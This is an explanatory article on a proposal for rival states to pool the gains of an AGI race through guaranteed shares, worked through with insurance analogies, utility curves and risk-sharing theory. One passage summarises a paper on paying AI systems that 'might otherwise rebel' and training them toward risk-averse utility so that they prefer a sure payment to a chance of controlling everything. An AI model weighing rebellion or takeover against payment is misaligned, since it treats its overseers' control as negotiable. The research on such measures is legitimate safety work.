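# Pooling the risk of the AGI race: guaranteed shares for states in place of a chance at the whole prize

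## What it means to share the AGI prize in advance

Pooling the risk of the AGI race is a proposal for states that may compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do. The states would agree, before anyone has won, that each will receive a fixed share of what the winner comes to control. The idea borrows from mutual insurance, in which people who face the same danger promise to cover one another's losses. Its advocates think a state with a modest chance of winning and a large chance of falling far behind would do better under such an agreement than in an open race.

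### The choice and its terms

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) compares racing for a 20% chance of controlling all power and resources with signing an agreement that guarantees a state 20% of them. The state's share is the same on average either way, but MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the United States and China to prefer the guarantee.

*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, uses purely illustrative figures in which two powers each hold 10 units of resources today, and the winner ends up with 10,000 and the loser with 1. The loser is therefore left with a tenth of what it had. With these figures, a state with a 20% chance of winning can expect 2,000.8 units on average. If it signs the sharing agreement, it is guaranteed 2,000. It gives up less than one unit on average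 and avoids the risk of ending up with 1. For a state that values every tenfold increase in resources equally, the gamble is worth only about six guaranteed units.

In this proposal, winning the race means gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others. Building AGI first might not be enough, because several states might build it within a short time of each other and the second might lose little by finishing later. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how AGI could produce a lead that large. They define AGI as AI that performs above at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and they argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. A state a year or two ahead at the start of such a period could be much further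 ahead by the end.

The prize is what the leading state would control if it shared nothing, which is 10,000 units on the illustrative scale. A state's fallback is what it keeps if it loses and no deal exists, which is 1 unit here. A guaranteed share is a fraction of the prize that a state receives no matter who wins. The pool is the group of states that have promised each other guaranteed shares.

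### From house fires to rival states

Suppose 100 households each have a house worth 100,000 dollars and a 1% chance of losing it to fire in any year. A household on its own loses 1,000 dollars a year on average, but in most years it loses nothing and in a bad year it loses the house. If all 100 agree to split every loss equally, one fire costs each household 1,000 dollars and two fires cost each 2,000. The average cost is still 1,000 dollars a year, but a ruinous year becomes very unlikely. If the fires are independent, more than five break out in the same year only about once in 2,000 years, so a member almost never pays more than 5,000 dollars.

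In this arrangement, the members share the risk among themselves instead of passing it to an outside company. Forethought points to this feature when it compares a deal between great powers to mutual insurance. The households also have to sign before they know whose house will burn, because an owner whose house has already been struck by lightning has nothing to offer the neighbours in return for their money.

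One difference between a pool of states and a household fire pool is that the AGI race happens only once. Households can estimate their risk from past fires, while states have to rely on judgement to estimate their odds in the race. Repetition also helps keep a household pool together, because a family that pays for its neighbour this year may need the neighbour's help next year. A state that has gained a decisive strategic advantage has no such future need to worry about.

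The pool would also have very few members, perhaps only two. A fire insurance pool of two households would work poorly, because such pools rely on bad luck averaging out over many houses. States in a race don't need large numbers, because what one loses the other gains. Forethought gives an example with two parties and two equally likely outcomes. In one outcome the first party has 100 units and the second has 25, and in the other the amounts are reversed. The total is 125 either way, so agreeing to split it evenly removes the whole risk and guarantees each party 62.5.

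The pool of states also reverses the direction of the payments, because one lucky member pays everybody else. In the fire pool, many lucky members each pay a little to an unlucky one, and a single fire costs each of them 1% of the value of a house. If five states in the pool each have a 20% chance and a 20% share, the winner hands over 8,000 of its 10,000 units, a far larger proportion than members of any household insurance scheme have to pay.

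Finally, neighbours can take a household to court if it refuses to pay, but great powers have no stronger authority to appeal to. A state owes the payment once it wins the AGI race, and winning also gives it the means to refuse.

### Shares, payments and aid

A guaranteed share is easy to confuse with two other arrangements that would also give something to states that don't win the race. One is a fixed payment to a state for staying out of the race, and the other is aid that the winner promises after it has won. The table shows what a state would end up with under each arrangement, using an arbitrary payment of 8 units.

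| Arrangement | If the state wins | If another state wins |
|---|---|---|
| Race, no deal | 10,000 | 1 |
| Guaranteed share of 20% | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Payment of 8 units for not racing | Does not arise: the state has left the race | 9 |
| Aid after the race | 10,000, less any aid it gives | 1, plus any aid it gets |

A state that takes the fixed payment sells its chance of winning for a known price, and the buyer keeps both the prize and the risk of losing it to another rival. Unlike a member of a pool, the seller can be paid at once and need not trust anyone later. But the buyer can then pay only from what it has now, which in the example is 10 units against a prize of 10,000. Forethought notes the same limit in deals between individuals: if most wealth arrives as a later windfall, bets made with present wealth will be small by comparison. A guaranteed share grows or shrinks with the prize.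 If the winner turns out to control 100,000 units, a 20% share is worth 20,000, while the payment is still worth 8.

States could also hold shares without agreeing to stop building AI. They could keep competing after they sign, with less at stake, or they could add limits on the race as separate terms of the agreement.

Aid after the race can seem generous enough to make any earlier bargain unnecessary. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, imagine a state so rich that spending 0.1% of its GDP on foreign aid would give everybody in the world an excellent quality of life. They write that it might then matter little whether the state gives 0.1%, 1% or 10%, and that the important thing is that it does not give 0%. On the illustrative scale, 0.1% of the prize is 10 units, as much as each power holds before the race, so even a gift that small could put a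 loser back roughly where it started.

A gift from the winner depends entirely on its goodwill, since the winner gets nothing in return and can stop giving whenever it likes. In a pool, each member promises to share if it wins in exchange for the same promise from the others, so a losing state has a claim to its share. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose making the agreement before superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arrives because, they argue, the winner will no longer have an incentive to share power afterwards.

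One reader, replying on the forum LessWrong to the announcement *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, suggested that some kinds of agents would not need to sign a deal in advance. They might work out later what they would have agreed to and then compensate the losers, as if an insurer paid everyone whose house had burned down, whether or not they held a policy. The reader conceded that there is no guarantee that all the agents would reason this well by the first time it mattered. A state that wants to be sure of its share would therefore have little reason to rely on being compensated later.

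### Where the proposal comes from

The oldest part of the argument is that people choose fairer rules when they do not know whom the rules will favour. The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that if people who maximise their expected utility choose a social arrangement without knowing their own position in it, they choose the one that maximises a weighted sum of everyone's utility. The philosopher John Rawls used a similar "veil of ignorance" in 1971 but thought that people behind it would protect the worst-off position. Forethought compares the argument to both, and adds that states before an AGI race are behind only a partial veil, because they know who they are and how strong they are but not who will win.

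Nick Bostrom applied this reasoning to advanced AI in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 28*, he thought it good to start collaborating early, while the parties don't yet know who will benefit more. He expected compromise over the gains to be easier than it looks, because extra resources matter less to people who already have many. In his example, most people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion galaxies. He also suggested that states could agree that if one state's GDP exceeded some very high fraction of world GDP, say 90%, it would distribute the excess evenly to all. This would guarantee everyone a share, though a small one, since on the scale used above the winner would keep about 9,000 units and spread about 1,000 over everyone.

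Two years later, Bostrom and colleagues framed the argument in terms of insurance. Nobody is sure when or where advanced AI will arrive, or who will build it, and most actors value additional wealth less the more they have. They therefore conclude that an "insurance-like scheme" that redistributes some of the gains would be generally advantageous. They extend the point to power, arguing that most people would prefer certain control over one life, their own, to a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none.

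Parallel work concerned companies. In a 2020 report from the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", by which AI firms would commit in advance to donate a significant part of any extremely large profits. Their main concern was fairness. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) then analysed the clause as a bargain between competing firms and found that it also lets them share risk, and that the benefit is largest where the competition is most dangerous.

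In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse applied the bargain to states again. They briefly suggest that the United States and China could bind themselves in advance so that whichever of them wins respects the other's national sovereignty and shares the benefits. They give this kind of agreement as one example of something that cannot wait, in a wider argument about which problems people can safely leave until superintelligent AI can help.

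Forethought developed the passage into a full proposal, with a mathematical appendix, on 13 March 2026. The announcement is bylined Forethought and finm, apparently the same Fin Moorhouse. The paper covers three kinds of early deal: over who gets which share of future resources, how large those resources turn out to be, and which moral or theoretical views prove correct. Only the deal over shares is a pool in the sense used here. In the paper's main example, the United States and China each have a 50% chance of a decisive strategic advantage and agree on 5,000 units each. Forethought argues that outsiders also have reason to welcome such a deal, because a single victor could impose its own narrow values on everyone, with no way to leave, while two surviving systems would leave room for comparison and for trade between people with different moral aims.

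### What the case takes for granted

Forethought states the assumptions behind its two-power example. Both powers are risk-averse about their share of future resources, both understand that without a deal one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage, and they agree on the odds. The wider case for pooling rests on four conditions:

- The members are risk-averse, meaning that they prefer a sure amount to a gamble with the same average. A state that cared only about the average would see no benefit in exchanging 2,000.8 expected units for a sure 2,000.
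- The members are truly uncertain who will win. A state that knew it would win would be giving away 8,000 units for nothing, and one that knew it would lose would have nothing to offer.
- The prize is divisible. The winner must control things that it can hand over in fractions, and a fifth of them must be worth having.
- The promise is enforceable, or at least the members have good grounds to expect the winner to keep it. It does not have to be certain. Forethought points out that if the terms are attractive enough, both sides can accept some chance that the deal falls apart.

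## How much a sure share is worth to a risk-averse state

The value of a guaranteed share depends on how risk-averse a state is. A slightly risk-averse state would want almost half of the prize in exchange for an even chance of winning all of it, while a strongly risk-averse state might accept less than a thousandth. Placing a state between these extremes requires a way to convert a gamble into the sure amount that the state would accept in its place.

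### Turning a gamble into a sure amount

The oldest rule for valuing a gamble is to take its average by multiplying each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. The mathematician Daniel Bernoulli began from this rule in a 1738 paper, published in English as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (Bernoulli, 1954), and noted that mathematicians generally agreed on it.

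The rule gives a strange answer in the St Petersburg paradox, a game in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. The player wins 1 unit if that happens on the first toss, 2 on the second, 4 on the third, and so on. Each further toss is half as likely and pays twice as much, so it adds another half unit to the average, which is therefore infinite. Yet few people would pay much to play. *Risk and choice*, a history of research on the subject, lists several early solutions, such as ignoring very unlikely outcomes or prizes too large for anyone to pay. Bernoulli's solution became standard.

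Bernoulli proposed that people average the usefulness of outcomes, not the outcomes themselves. He assumed that the usefulness of a small gain is inversely proportional to a person's wealth, so an extra ducat means half as much to someone with twice the wealth. Adding up the usefulness of small gains then produces a logarithm. For a player whose satisfaction is the logarithm of the prize, the St Petersburg game is worth exactly 2 units, even though its average prize is infinite.

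Economists now call the usefulness of an outcome its utility, and the average of the utilities, weighted by probability, expected utility. Suppose a state has a probability p of winning a prize V and otherwise falls back to w. If u is its utility function, then

expected utility of racing = p × u(V) + (1 − p) × u(w)

A utility function is concave if each extra unit of resources adds less utility than the one before. The economist Yvan Lengwiler points out that risk aversion, and therefore the demand for insurance, comes from combining this diminishing marginal utility with averaging utility over possible outcomes.

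The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount whose utility equals the gamble's expected utility. It is an amount of resources, so a state can compare it directly with the share that a pool offers. Utility figures mean little by themselves because they can be rescaled without changing which options a state prefers.

### Two powers at even odds

In the two-power example at even odds, Forethought takes the utility of any amount to be its base-10 logarithm. The utility of winning 10,000 units is therefore 4, because 10,000 is 10 to the power 4, and the utility of the loser's 1 unit is 0. The expected utility of racing is

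0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2

A guaranteed 100 units (10²) has a utility of 2, so each power would be indifferent between that amount and racing, although racing gives it 5,000.5 units on average. An even split would give each power 5,000 units, fifty times the certainty equivalent of 100.

The gap is this wide because, on a logarithmic scale, winning everything is only slightly better than having half. The utility of 5,000 units is about 3.7. A power that gave up a sure 5,000 for the gamble would have an equal chance of gaining 0.3 in utility or losing 3.7.

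Together the two powers need at least 200 of the pool's 10,000 units to prefer a deal, which leaves a surplus of 9,800. Any split that gives each side more than 1% is better for both than racing. Forethought describes the surplus as the most that the two sides together would give up to secure a deal. Monitoring, delay and clumsy joint administration could in principle use up nearly 98% of the prize, and both powers would still be better off than in a race if they divided the rest evenly.

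In the conference talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, the technologist Eric Drexler (2018) had used the same arithmetic for a broader argument about conflict. He adopted logarithmic utility "for illustrative purposes" and asked what happens when total resources grow a thousandfold. If two parties each hold half of everything today and keep their halves through the expansion, each one's utility rises by 3. If one of them instead takes 90% of the new total, its utility rises by about 3.26, and if it takes everything, by 3.3. Drexler concluded that trying to grab everything would provoke conflict for a small gain, and that each party would do best to aim for a division that the others found reasonable.

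### How far the result depends on the curve

Forethought chose the logarithm assuming that both powers care about the order of magnitude of the resources they end up with. A government could easily value resources differently, which would change the certainty equivalent enormously.

Economists often describe how risk-averse a state is with a single number, the index of relative risk aversion, γ. Doubling the state's resources divides the value of one more unit by 2 to the power γ. If the index is 0, an extra unit is always worth the same, so the state is risk-neutral and cares only about averages. Square-root utility has an index of 0.5, logarithmic utility has an index of 1, and a utility of minus one over resources has an index of 2.

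To illustrate these numbers, suppose a state can toss a coin that doubles its resources on heads but loses it some fraction of them on tails. A state with logarithmic utility would risk losing up to half, a state with an index of 2 would risk up to a third, and a risk-neutral state would risk everything. The table lists these limits alongside the value of an even chance in the AGI race.

| Utility of r units | Index | Largest loss risked on a coin toss to double | Certainty equivalent of the race | Surplus for two powers |
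|---|---|---|---|---|
| r (risk-neutral) | 0 | 100% | 5,000.5 | −1 |
| √r | 0.5 | 66% | 2,550 | 4,900 |
| log r | 1 | 50% | 100 | 9,800 |
| −1/r^0.4 | 1.4 | 42% | 5.3 | 9,989 |
| −1/r | 2 | 33% | 2 | 9,996 |

The method in every row is to average the utilities of winning and losing, then find the sure amount with that average utility. With square-root utility, winning has a utility of 100 and losing 1, so the average is 50.5 and the sure amount is 50.5 squared, or about 2,550 units. With a utility of minus one over resources, winning has a utility of −0.0001 and losing −1, so the average is almost exactly −0.5, which is the utility of 2 units. A state with this second utility values an even chance of controlling 10,000 units at hardly more than the 1 unit it would have if it were certain to lose.

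The surplus for two risk-neutral powers is slightly negative because the pool divides only the winner's 10,000 units and leaves out the 1 unit the loser would have kept.

Every risk-averse state in the table prefers an even split to the race, but the smallest share each would accept ranges from about a quarter of the prize down to 0.02%. States whose attitudes look fairly similar in the coin toss therefore have very different bargaining positions. Two powers with square-root utility would still prefer a deal to the race if the deal used up almost half the prize, but not if it used up 98%.

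MacAskill and Moorhouse write in a footnote to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that people usually have an index above 1, and cite US federal guidelines for cost-benefit analysis that assume 1.4. If states were like people in this respect, the logarithm would understate the case for pooling, since at 1.4 an even chance at the prize is worth only about 5 units. But these figures describe how individuals value their own income. A leader who wants resources for a national or ideological project may value the last thousand units almost as much as the first, and would then be closer to the top of the table.

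The index also affects whether a state would want the race to happen at all. With logarithmic utility, an even chance at the prize is worth 100 units, so each power in Forethought's example would rather race than keep its present 10. With an index of 1.4 or 2, the race is worth less than 10 units, and both powers would prefer that nobody built AGI. In all three cases, both would prefer an even split to either alternative.

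A larger prize separates the curves further. Suppose the winner gets a million units and the loser still gets 1. With square-root utility, the race is worth about 250,500 units, still about a quarter of the prize. With logarithmic utility, it is worth 1,000 units, so the smallest acceptable share falls from 1% to 0.1%. With a utility of minus one over resources, it is worth about 2 units, as before, because that utility stays below zero however large the prize becomes.

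Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) relies on a similar ceiling. It discusses paying AI systems that might otherwise rebel, and recommends training them towards the utility function 1 − e^(−αw), where w is wealth in dollars and α sets how cautious the system is. With α at 0.01, an AI system would choose a 51% chance of about $394 over a 50% chance of controlling everything. A certain payment of about $69 would also be enough.

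An example in the same paper also shows why a state's everyday conduct may be a poor guide to its attitude to the AGI race. With α ten thousand times smaller, the system is almost indifferent between a sure $1,000 and an even chance of $2,001, so it looks nearly risk-neutral over sums of that size. Yet it would still give up an even chance of controlling everything for a 51% chance of about $3.9 million. A state's finance ministry might likewise judge ordinary projects only by their average outcome, even though the state would give up a great deal to avoid losing the race.

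A single utility curve also probably doesn't fit the whole range from present resources to the prize. In a later article, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler considers someone who lives on $100,000 a year. Under logarithmic utility, a rise to $200,000 is worth as much to that person as receiving $200 million instead of $100 million. Drexler argues that most people would be far more eager to double what they have now than to double a windfall that had already changed their lives. If governments think the same way, going from half the prize to all of it matters even less to them than logarithmic utility implies.

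Drexler says this holds only if decision-makers face the whole expansion as a single choice, viewed from today. If the gains from AGI arrived in many smaller steps, a state might get used to each new level and want to double it as keenly as it once wanted to double its 10 units. A sure share would then look less generous with every step. He also sets aside the desire for power over others, which more resources do not satisfy.

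### When losing is tolerable

A loser might keep more than 1 unit, for instance if the winner leaves it alone, or if it continues to trade with the winner and picks up the winner's technology. The next table shows how the certainty equivalent of racing changes as the loser keeps more, with the odds still even and the prize still 10,000.

| Loser keeps | Risk-neutral | √r | log r | −1/r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
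| 1 | 5,000.5 | 2,550 | 100 | 2 |
| 10 | 5,005 | 2,661 | 316 | 20 |
| 100 | 5,050 | 3,025 | 1,000 | 198 |
| 1,000 | 5,500 | 4,331 | 3,162 | 1,818 |

For a state with logarithmic utility and even odds of winning, the certainty equivalent of the race is the square root of the prize multiplied by what the loser keeps. With a prize of 10,000 units, if the loser keeps 1,000 units instead of 1, the value of racing rises from 100 to about 3,160 for each state. The combined surplus two powers get from sharing the prize instead of racing then falls from 9,800 to about 3,675. An even split is still worth about 1.6 times as much as racing, but a deal that wasted half the prize would leave both sides worse off than if they had raced.

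The differences between attitudes to risk also shrink as the loser keeps more. When the loser keeps 1 unit, a power with square-root utility values the race more than a thousand times as highly as one with a risk-aversion index of 2. When the loser keeps 1,000 units, the ratio is about 2.4. Disagreement about how risk-averse states are therefore matters most when losing is close to ruin.

A small change in what the loser keeps can greatly change the value of racing. In the earlier example, a winner that gives away just 0.1% of its resources leaves the loser with 11 units instead of 1. If both powers could count on such a gift, the logarithmic value of racing would more than triple, to about 330 units. A state that trusts the winner to be generous therefore has less reason to want a guaranteed share, although the share remains far larger than the gift.

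If the loser keeps 0.01 units instead of 1, the average outcome of the race barely changes, but the race's value to a power with logarithmic utility falls from 100 units to 10. If the loser keeps nothing, the logarithm is minus infinity. Such a power would then give up a 99.9% chance of winning for any guaranteed share, however small, which no real government would do. Forethought's choice of 1 unit for the loser therefore affects its result as much as its choice of the logarithm. Square-root utility avoids this problem, because an even chance of winning is still worth 2,500 units when the loser keeps nothing.

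### Ten states with a 10% chance each

The benefit of pooling can be greater for a state with a small chance of winning. Suppose ten states each have a 10% chance at the prize, losers again fall back to 1, and utility is logarithmic. The expected utility of racing is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, and the certainty equivalent is 10 to the power 0.4, or about 2.5 units. An equal share of the pool is 1,000 units, about 400 times as much. The ten certainty equivalents add up to 25 units, which leaves a surplus of 9,975 from the pool of 10,000.

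Each state's average outcome in the race is about 1,001 units, but almost all of that comes from its one-in-ten chance of winning. Nine times out of ten it ends up with 1 unit. If each state starts with 10 units, as in the two-power example, the race is worth a quarter of what it already has to a risk-averse state.

The conclusion also holds for states that mind risk much less. With square-root utility, a 10% chance at the prize is worth about 119 units, so an equal share of 1,000 units is worth more than eight times as much. In the two-power example, an even split was worth almost twice as much as racing to a state with the same attitude to risk.

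Adding members increases the advantage only up to a point. With logarithmic utility and equal odds, the ratio between an equal share and the value of racing peaks at nine or ten states. With a hundred states, racing is worth about 1.1 units to each and an equal share is 100 units, so the ratio has dropped to about 90. It drops because each new member makes the shares smaller, while the value of racing cannot fall below what a loser keeps.

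### When a sure 20% is better than a 20% chance

A general condition for logarithmic utility lets us test whether MacAskill and Moorhouse's claim about a guaranteed 20% holds for different prizes and fallbacks.

Let s be the guaranteed share, so that a member of the pool receives s × V. It prefers the share to the race if

log(s × V) > p × log V + (1 − p) × log w

The left side equals log s + log V. Moving the terms in V and w to one side gives

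(1 − p) × (log V − log w) > −log s

Dividing by 1 − p and removing the logarithms leaves

V/w > s^(−1/(1 − p))

The condition depends only on the ratio of the prize to the fallback. For a 20% share and a 20% chance, the right side is 0.2 to the power −1.25, or about 7.5, so the prize has to be at least about 7.5 times what the state would keep if it lost. In Forethought's example the prize is 10,000 times as large, so the claim holds there by a wide margin.

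The threshold exists because a state that signs gives up its chance of winning. If the prize is exactly five times the fallback, a 20% share equals the fallback, so signing guarantees the state only what it would have kept if it lost. If the prize is between 5 and 7.5 times the fallback, the share is larger than what a loser keeps, but not by enough to make up for the lost chance.

Turned around, the same condition gives the smallest share that a state with a 20% chance should accept.

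| Prize as a multiple of the fallback | Smallest share worth more than a 20% chance |
|---|---|
| 2 | 57% |
| 5 | 28% |
| 7.5 | 20% |
| 10 | 16% |
| 100 | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.06% |

The threshold for a 20% share changes little with the utility curve. It is a prize about 10.5 times the fallback with square-root utility, 6.6 times with a risk-aversion index of 1.4, and 6 times with an index of 2. For a nearly risk-neutral state, with an index of 0.1, it is about 32 times. How much a state would give up to avoid the race depends heavily on its attitude to risk, but when the prize is hundreds or thousands of times the fallback, almost any degree of risk aversion makes a proportional share better than racing.

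The claim is even safer as MacAskill and Moorhouse phrase it, because they do not mention the loser keeping anything. If the loser gets nothing, a sure 20% and a 20% chance of everything have the same average. Forethought cites Jensen's inequality: for any concave utility function, the utility of an average is higher than the average of the utilities. Every risk-averse state therefore prefers the sure share, whatever the shape of its utility curve. MacAskill and Moorhouse make the same comparison for a state in the lead, which they say should prefer 80% of a very large pie to an 80% chance of all of it and a 20% chance of nothing. If the loser keeps something, a state with logarithmic utility still prefers the sure 80% as long as the whole pie is worth more than about 3 times what the loser keeps.

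The threshold exists only because the pool divides the prize but not the fallbacks. If five equally strong states also pooled the 1 unit that each of the four losers would have kept, each state would receive 20% of the prize plus 80% of one fallback, which equals its average payoff from racing. Any risk-averse state would prefer that arrangement to racing, whatever the size of the prize.

If the states share only the prize, the claim fails when losers do well. On a prize of 10,000 units, a state with logarithmic utility and a 20% chance of winning should refuse a guaranteed 20% share if it expects to keep more than about 1,340 units after losing. That is 134 times what each power holds today in Forethought's example. A government might still expect to keep roughly that much if it thought that AGI would make every country far richer and that no winner could stop the others from sharing in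 the growth.

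## Which risks a pool removes and which remain

In the examples so far, the prize is always 10,000 units and one of the competing states always wins it. A government deciding whether to sign would not know which state will win, how large the prize will be, whether any state will gain a decisive lead, or whether a catastrophe such as loss of control over AI will ruin everyone.

A pool can remove the uncertainty about which state wins. The other three risks are aggregate, meaning they affect all members together. If the prize turns out small, no member has a large one to share, so the members can decide who bears more of the shortfall but cannot eliminate it.

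### Why two members are enough

In the household fire pool, each new member reduces the risk only a little. A household on its own faces a yearly loss with a standard deviation (a common measure of spread) of about 9,950 dollars. In a pool of two, each household's standard deviation is still about 7,000 dollars, and in a pool of 100 it is 995.

Two states competing for one prize can remove the spread in their outcomes entirely by pooling, whatever their odds, because one wins when the other loses. If one has an 80% chance of winning and the other 20%, the pool still receives 10,000 units for certain.

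The offset is exact only if the winner is certain to be a member of the pool. If a third state with a 20% chance of winning stays outside, the other two have nothing to divide one time in five. Pooling would still help them, because Forethought shows that two risk-averse parties can always find a deal that both prefer to no deal, as long as their outcomes aren't perfectly correlated.

### Dividing a prize of unknown size

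If the prize could be worth either 1,000 or 100,000 units, a state guaranteed half of it would receive either 500 or 50,000, so it would still face a large risk. The members might do better by dividing a small prize differently from a large one.

Economists worked out the theory of such agreements in the 1960s. Borch (1962), in *Equilibrium in a Reinsurance Market*, studied how insurers trade risks with one another, and Robert Wilson extended the theory in 1968 to other groups that share an uncertain payoff. An agreement is efficient if no change to it could benefit one member without harming another. The condition for this, often called the Borch rule, concerns marginal utility, which is the value to a member of one extra unit:

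u₁′(y₁) ÷ u₂′(y₂) = the same number in every outcome

Here y₁ and y₂ are the amounts two members receive, and u₁′ and u₂′ are their marginal utilities. If the ratio were higher in one outcome than in another, both members could gain from a trade that gave the first a little more in that outcome and a little less in the other. They could keep trading until the ratio was the same in both outcomes.

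Forethought gives an example of such a trade. Annie and Bob will each own half of a pie that is equally likely to be 200 units or 20. Annie is risk-neutral, and Bob has logarithmic utility. Bob agrees to pay Annie 30 units if the pie is big, and Annie agrees to pay Bob 8 if it is small.

| | Big pie | Small pie | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annie, no deal | 100 | 10 | 55 |
| Bob, no deal | 100 | 10 | 31.6 |
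| Annie, with the deal | 130 | 2 | 66 |
| Bob, with the deal | 70 | 18 | 35.5 |

Bob gives up 11 units on average, but he is better off because he has more when the pie is small.

The Borch rule implies that Annie and Bob could trade further. Before the deal, an extra unit was worth ten times as much to Bob with the small pie as with the big one. After the deal, it is still worth about four times as much, while Annie values an extra unit the same whichever pie they get. If Bob took all 20 units of the small pie and 63 of the big one, he would be as well off as under Forethought's terms, and Annie's average would rise from 66 to 68.5. Bob would still have far less with the small pie than with the big one, but the trade has to stop there because Annie would have none of the small pie left to give him.

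In an efficient agreement among risk-averse members who agree on the odds, the amount each member receives depends only on the total, and everyone receives more when the total is larger. *Representative Consumer's Risk Aversion and Efficient Risk-Sharing Rules* (Hara and Kuzmics, 2004) traces this result to Borch and Wilson. Under such an agreement, a pool of states that aimed only to share risk would give the winner no bonus for winning.

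The actuarial paper *Optimal risk exchanges* points out that the form of an efficient agreement depends on the members' utility functions, not on the probabilities of the outcomes. Two states could therefore write an efficient formula without knowing how likely a large prize is, as long as they don't disagree about it. If one state thought a large prize was much more likely than the other did, it would want a larger share of a large prize and accept a smaller share of a small one.

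The Borch rule requires only that the ratio of members' marginal utilities stay constant, so it does not determine how much each member gets overall. Borch also found that insurers who bought and sold risk at a market price would not in general reach an efficient agreement, so they would have to negotiate one.

### Fixed fractions and floors

Guaranteeing each member a fixed percentage of the prize is efficient if the members are equally risk-averse. Suppose two states have the same constant index of relative risk aversion, γ. The marginal utility of r units is then proportional to r^(−γ), so the Borch rule requires (y₁/y₂)^(−γ), and therefore y₁/y₂, to be the same in every outcome. If the two states agree to split a prize of 1,000 units 80:20, they should split a prize of a million units the same way.

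Percentage shares work less well when states differ in their attitudes to risk. Suppose a state with logarithmic utility and a less risk-averse one with square-root utility would split a prize of 10,000 units evenly. The Borch rule then makes the logarithmic state's amount proportional to the square root of the other state's amount, which gives the following divisions.

| Prize | Logarithmic state | Square-root state | Logarithmic state's fraction |
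|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98 | 2 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 854 | 146 | 85% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 | 20% |
| 1,000,000 | 68,000 | 932,000 | 7% |

The more risk-averse state takes most of a small prize and a modest part of a large one. Hara and Kuzmics prove that this pattern holds whenever members have constant but different indices of risk aversion. The fraction going to the least risk-averse members approaches 100% as the total grows without limit, and the fraction going to the most risk-averse members approaches 100% as the total shrinks towards zero.

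A treaty could approximate this curve by combining a floor with a share. Suppose the prize is equally likely to be 1,000 or 100,000 units. The logarithmic state would value an even split as much as a guaranteed 5,000 units, and the square-root state would value it as much as a guaranteed 15,100 or so. If the logarithmic state instead received the first 900 units and 29% of everything above 1,000, and the other state received the rest, these values would rise to about 5,200 and 18,900. The floor would protect the more risk-averse state against a small prize, but not against there being no prize.

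*How suboptimal are linear sharing rules* reports significant losses for investors who have to share the proceeds of a common portfolio by a linear rule when their attitudes to risk differ widely. Those investors also have to agree on what to invest in, so only part of the loss comes from the sharing rule. States with very different attitudes to risk would probably still find it worthwhile to negotiate a floor.

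### States that would rather gamble

Risk-seeking members, who prefer a gamble to a guaranteed amount equal to its average payout, would want an agreement that increases their risk. Lauzier, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal risk sharing, equilibria, and welfare with empirically realistic risk attitudes*, give an example in which several people own equal parts of a fixed total. They roll a fair die with one side for each person, and the winner takes everything. Each person's average payout stays the same but their risk increases, so risk-seekers all prefer to roll the die.

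Lauzier and colleagues use the term "jackpot allocation" for any arrangement in which one member takes the total. They prove that if all members are strictly risk-seeking, every efficient agreement is a jackpot allocation. Their method also covers unequal holdings, because a member who owns 30% of the total can exchange that share for a 30% chance of everything.

The AGI race is already close to a jackpot allocation. If two powers each valued resources by the square of the amount, an even chance at 10,000 units would be worth as much to each as a guaranteed share of about 7,070. Both would prefer sharing only if the pool held more than about 14,140 units, and it holds only 10,000.

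One risk-seeking state would not necessarily prevent the others from pooling. Lauzier and colleagues show that in an efficient agreement between risk-averse and risk-seeking members, the risk-averse members all receive more when their combined share is larger, while the risk-seekers gamble among themselves. In one of their examples, the total varies between 0 and 2. The risk-averse members divide it when it is at most 5/9, and the risk-seekers gamble for it when it is larger.

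These theorems assume that nobody can end up with less than zero, that the total has an upper limit, and that the members can draw lots. Lauzier and colleagues also consider people who are mostly risk-averse but like small chances of large gains. Under specific assumptions, such people do best to gamble over small totals and share large ones proportionally. If governments had similar attitudes, the size of the AGI prize would be a reason for them to share it.

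### When the prize has no finite average

The possible sizes of the prize may have a fat tail, meaning that enormous values are unlikely but too likely to ignore. Suppose the prize is at least 10,000 units, and the chance of exceeding a given size falls only tenfold for each hundredfold increase in size. The prize then has a 10% chance of exceeding a million units and a 1% chance of exceeding 100 million. Its average is infinite, like that of the St Petersburg game. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) note in *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion* that researchers have fitted distributions with infinite averages to the financial returns from some technological innovations.

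A risk-neutral state would not give up a 20% chance at such a prize for any fixed payment, because the average payoff from that chance is infinite. It could accept a share of the prize instead. For a prize of any given size, a 20% chance and a 20% share have the same average value, apart from the 1 unit that a loser keeps. A 20.008% share makes up for that unit even with the smallest possible prize, so the negotiators don't need to estimate the prize. A state with logarithmic utility would accept a fixed payment of about 9.4 units for its 20% chance, but only because it cares so little about the largest prizes.

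Any real prize has some upper limit, so its average is finite. But the average may depend almost entirely on where the limit lies. In this example, the average is about 190,000 units if the prize cannot exceed a million and about 200 million if it cannot exceed a trillion. Two governments with different views about the limit would struggle to agree on a fair fixed payment, while a percentage would not require them to agree on the limit.

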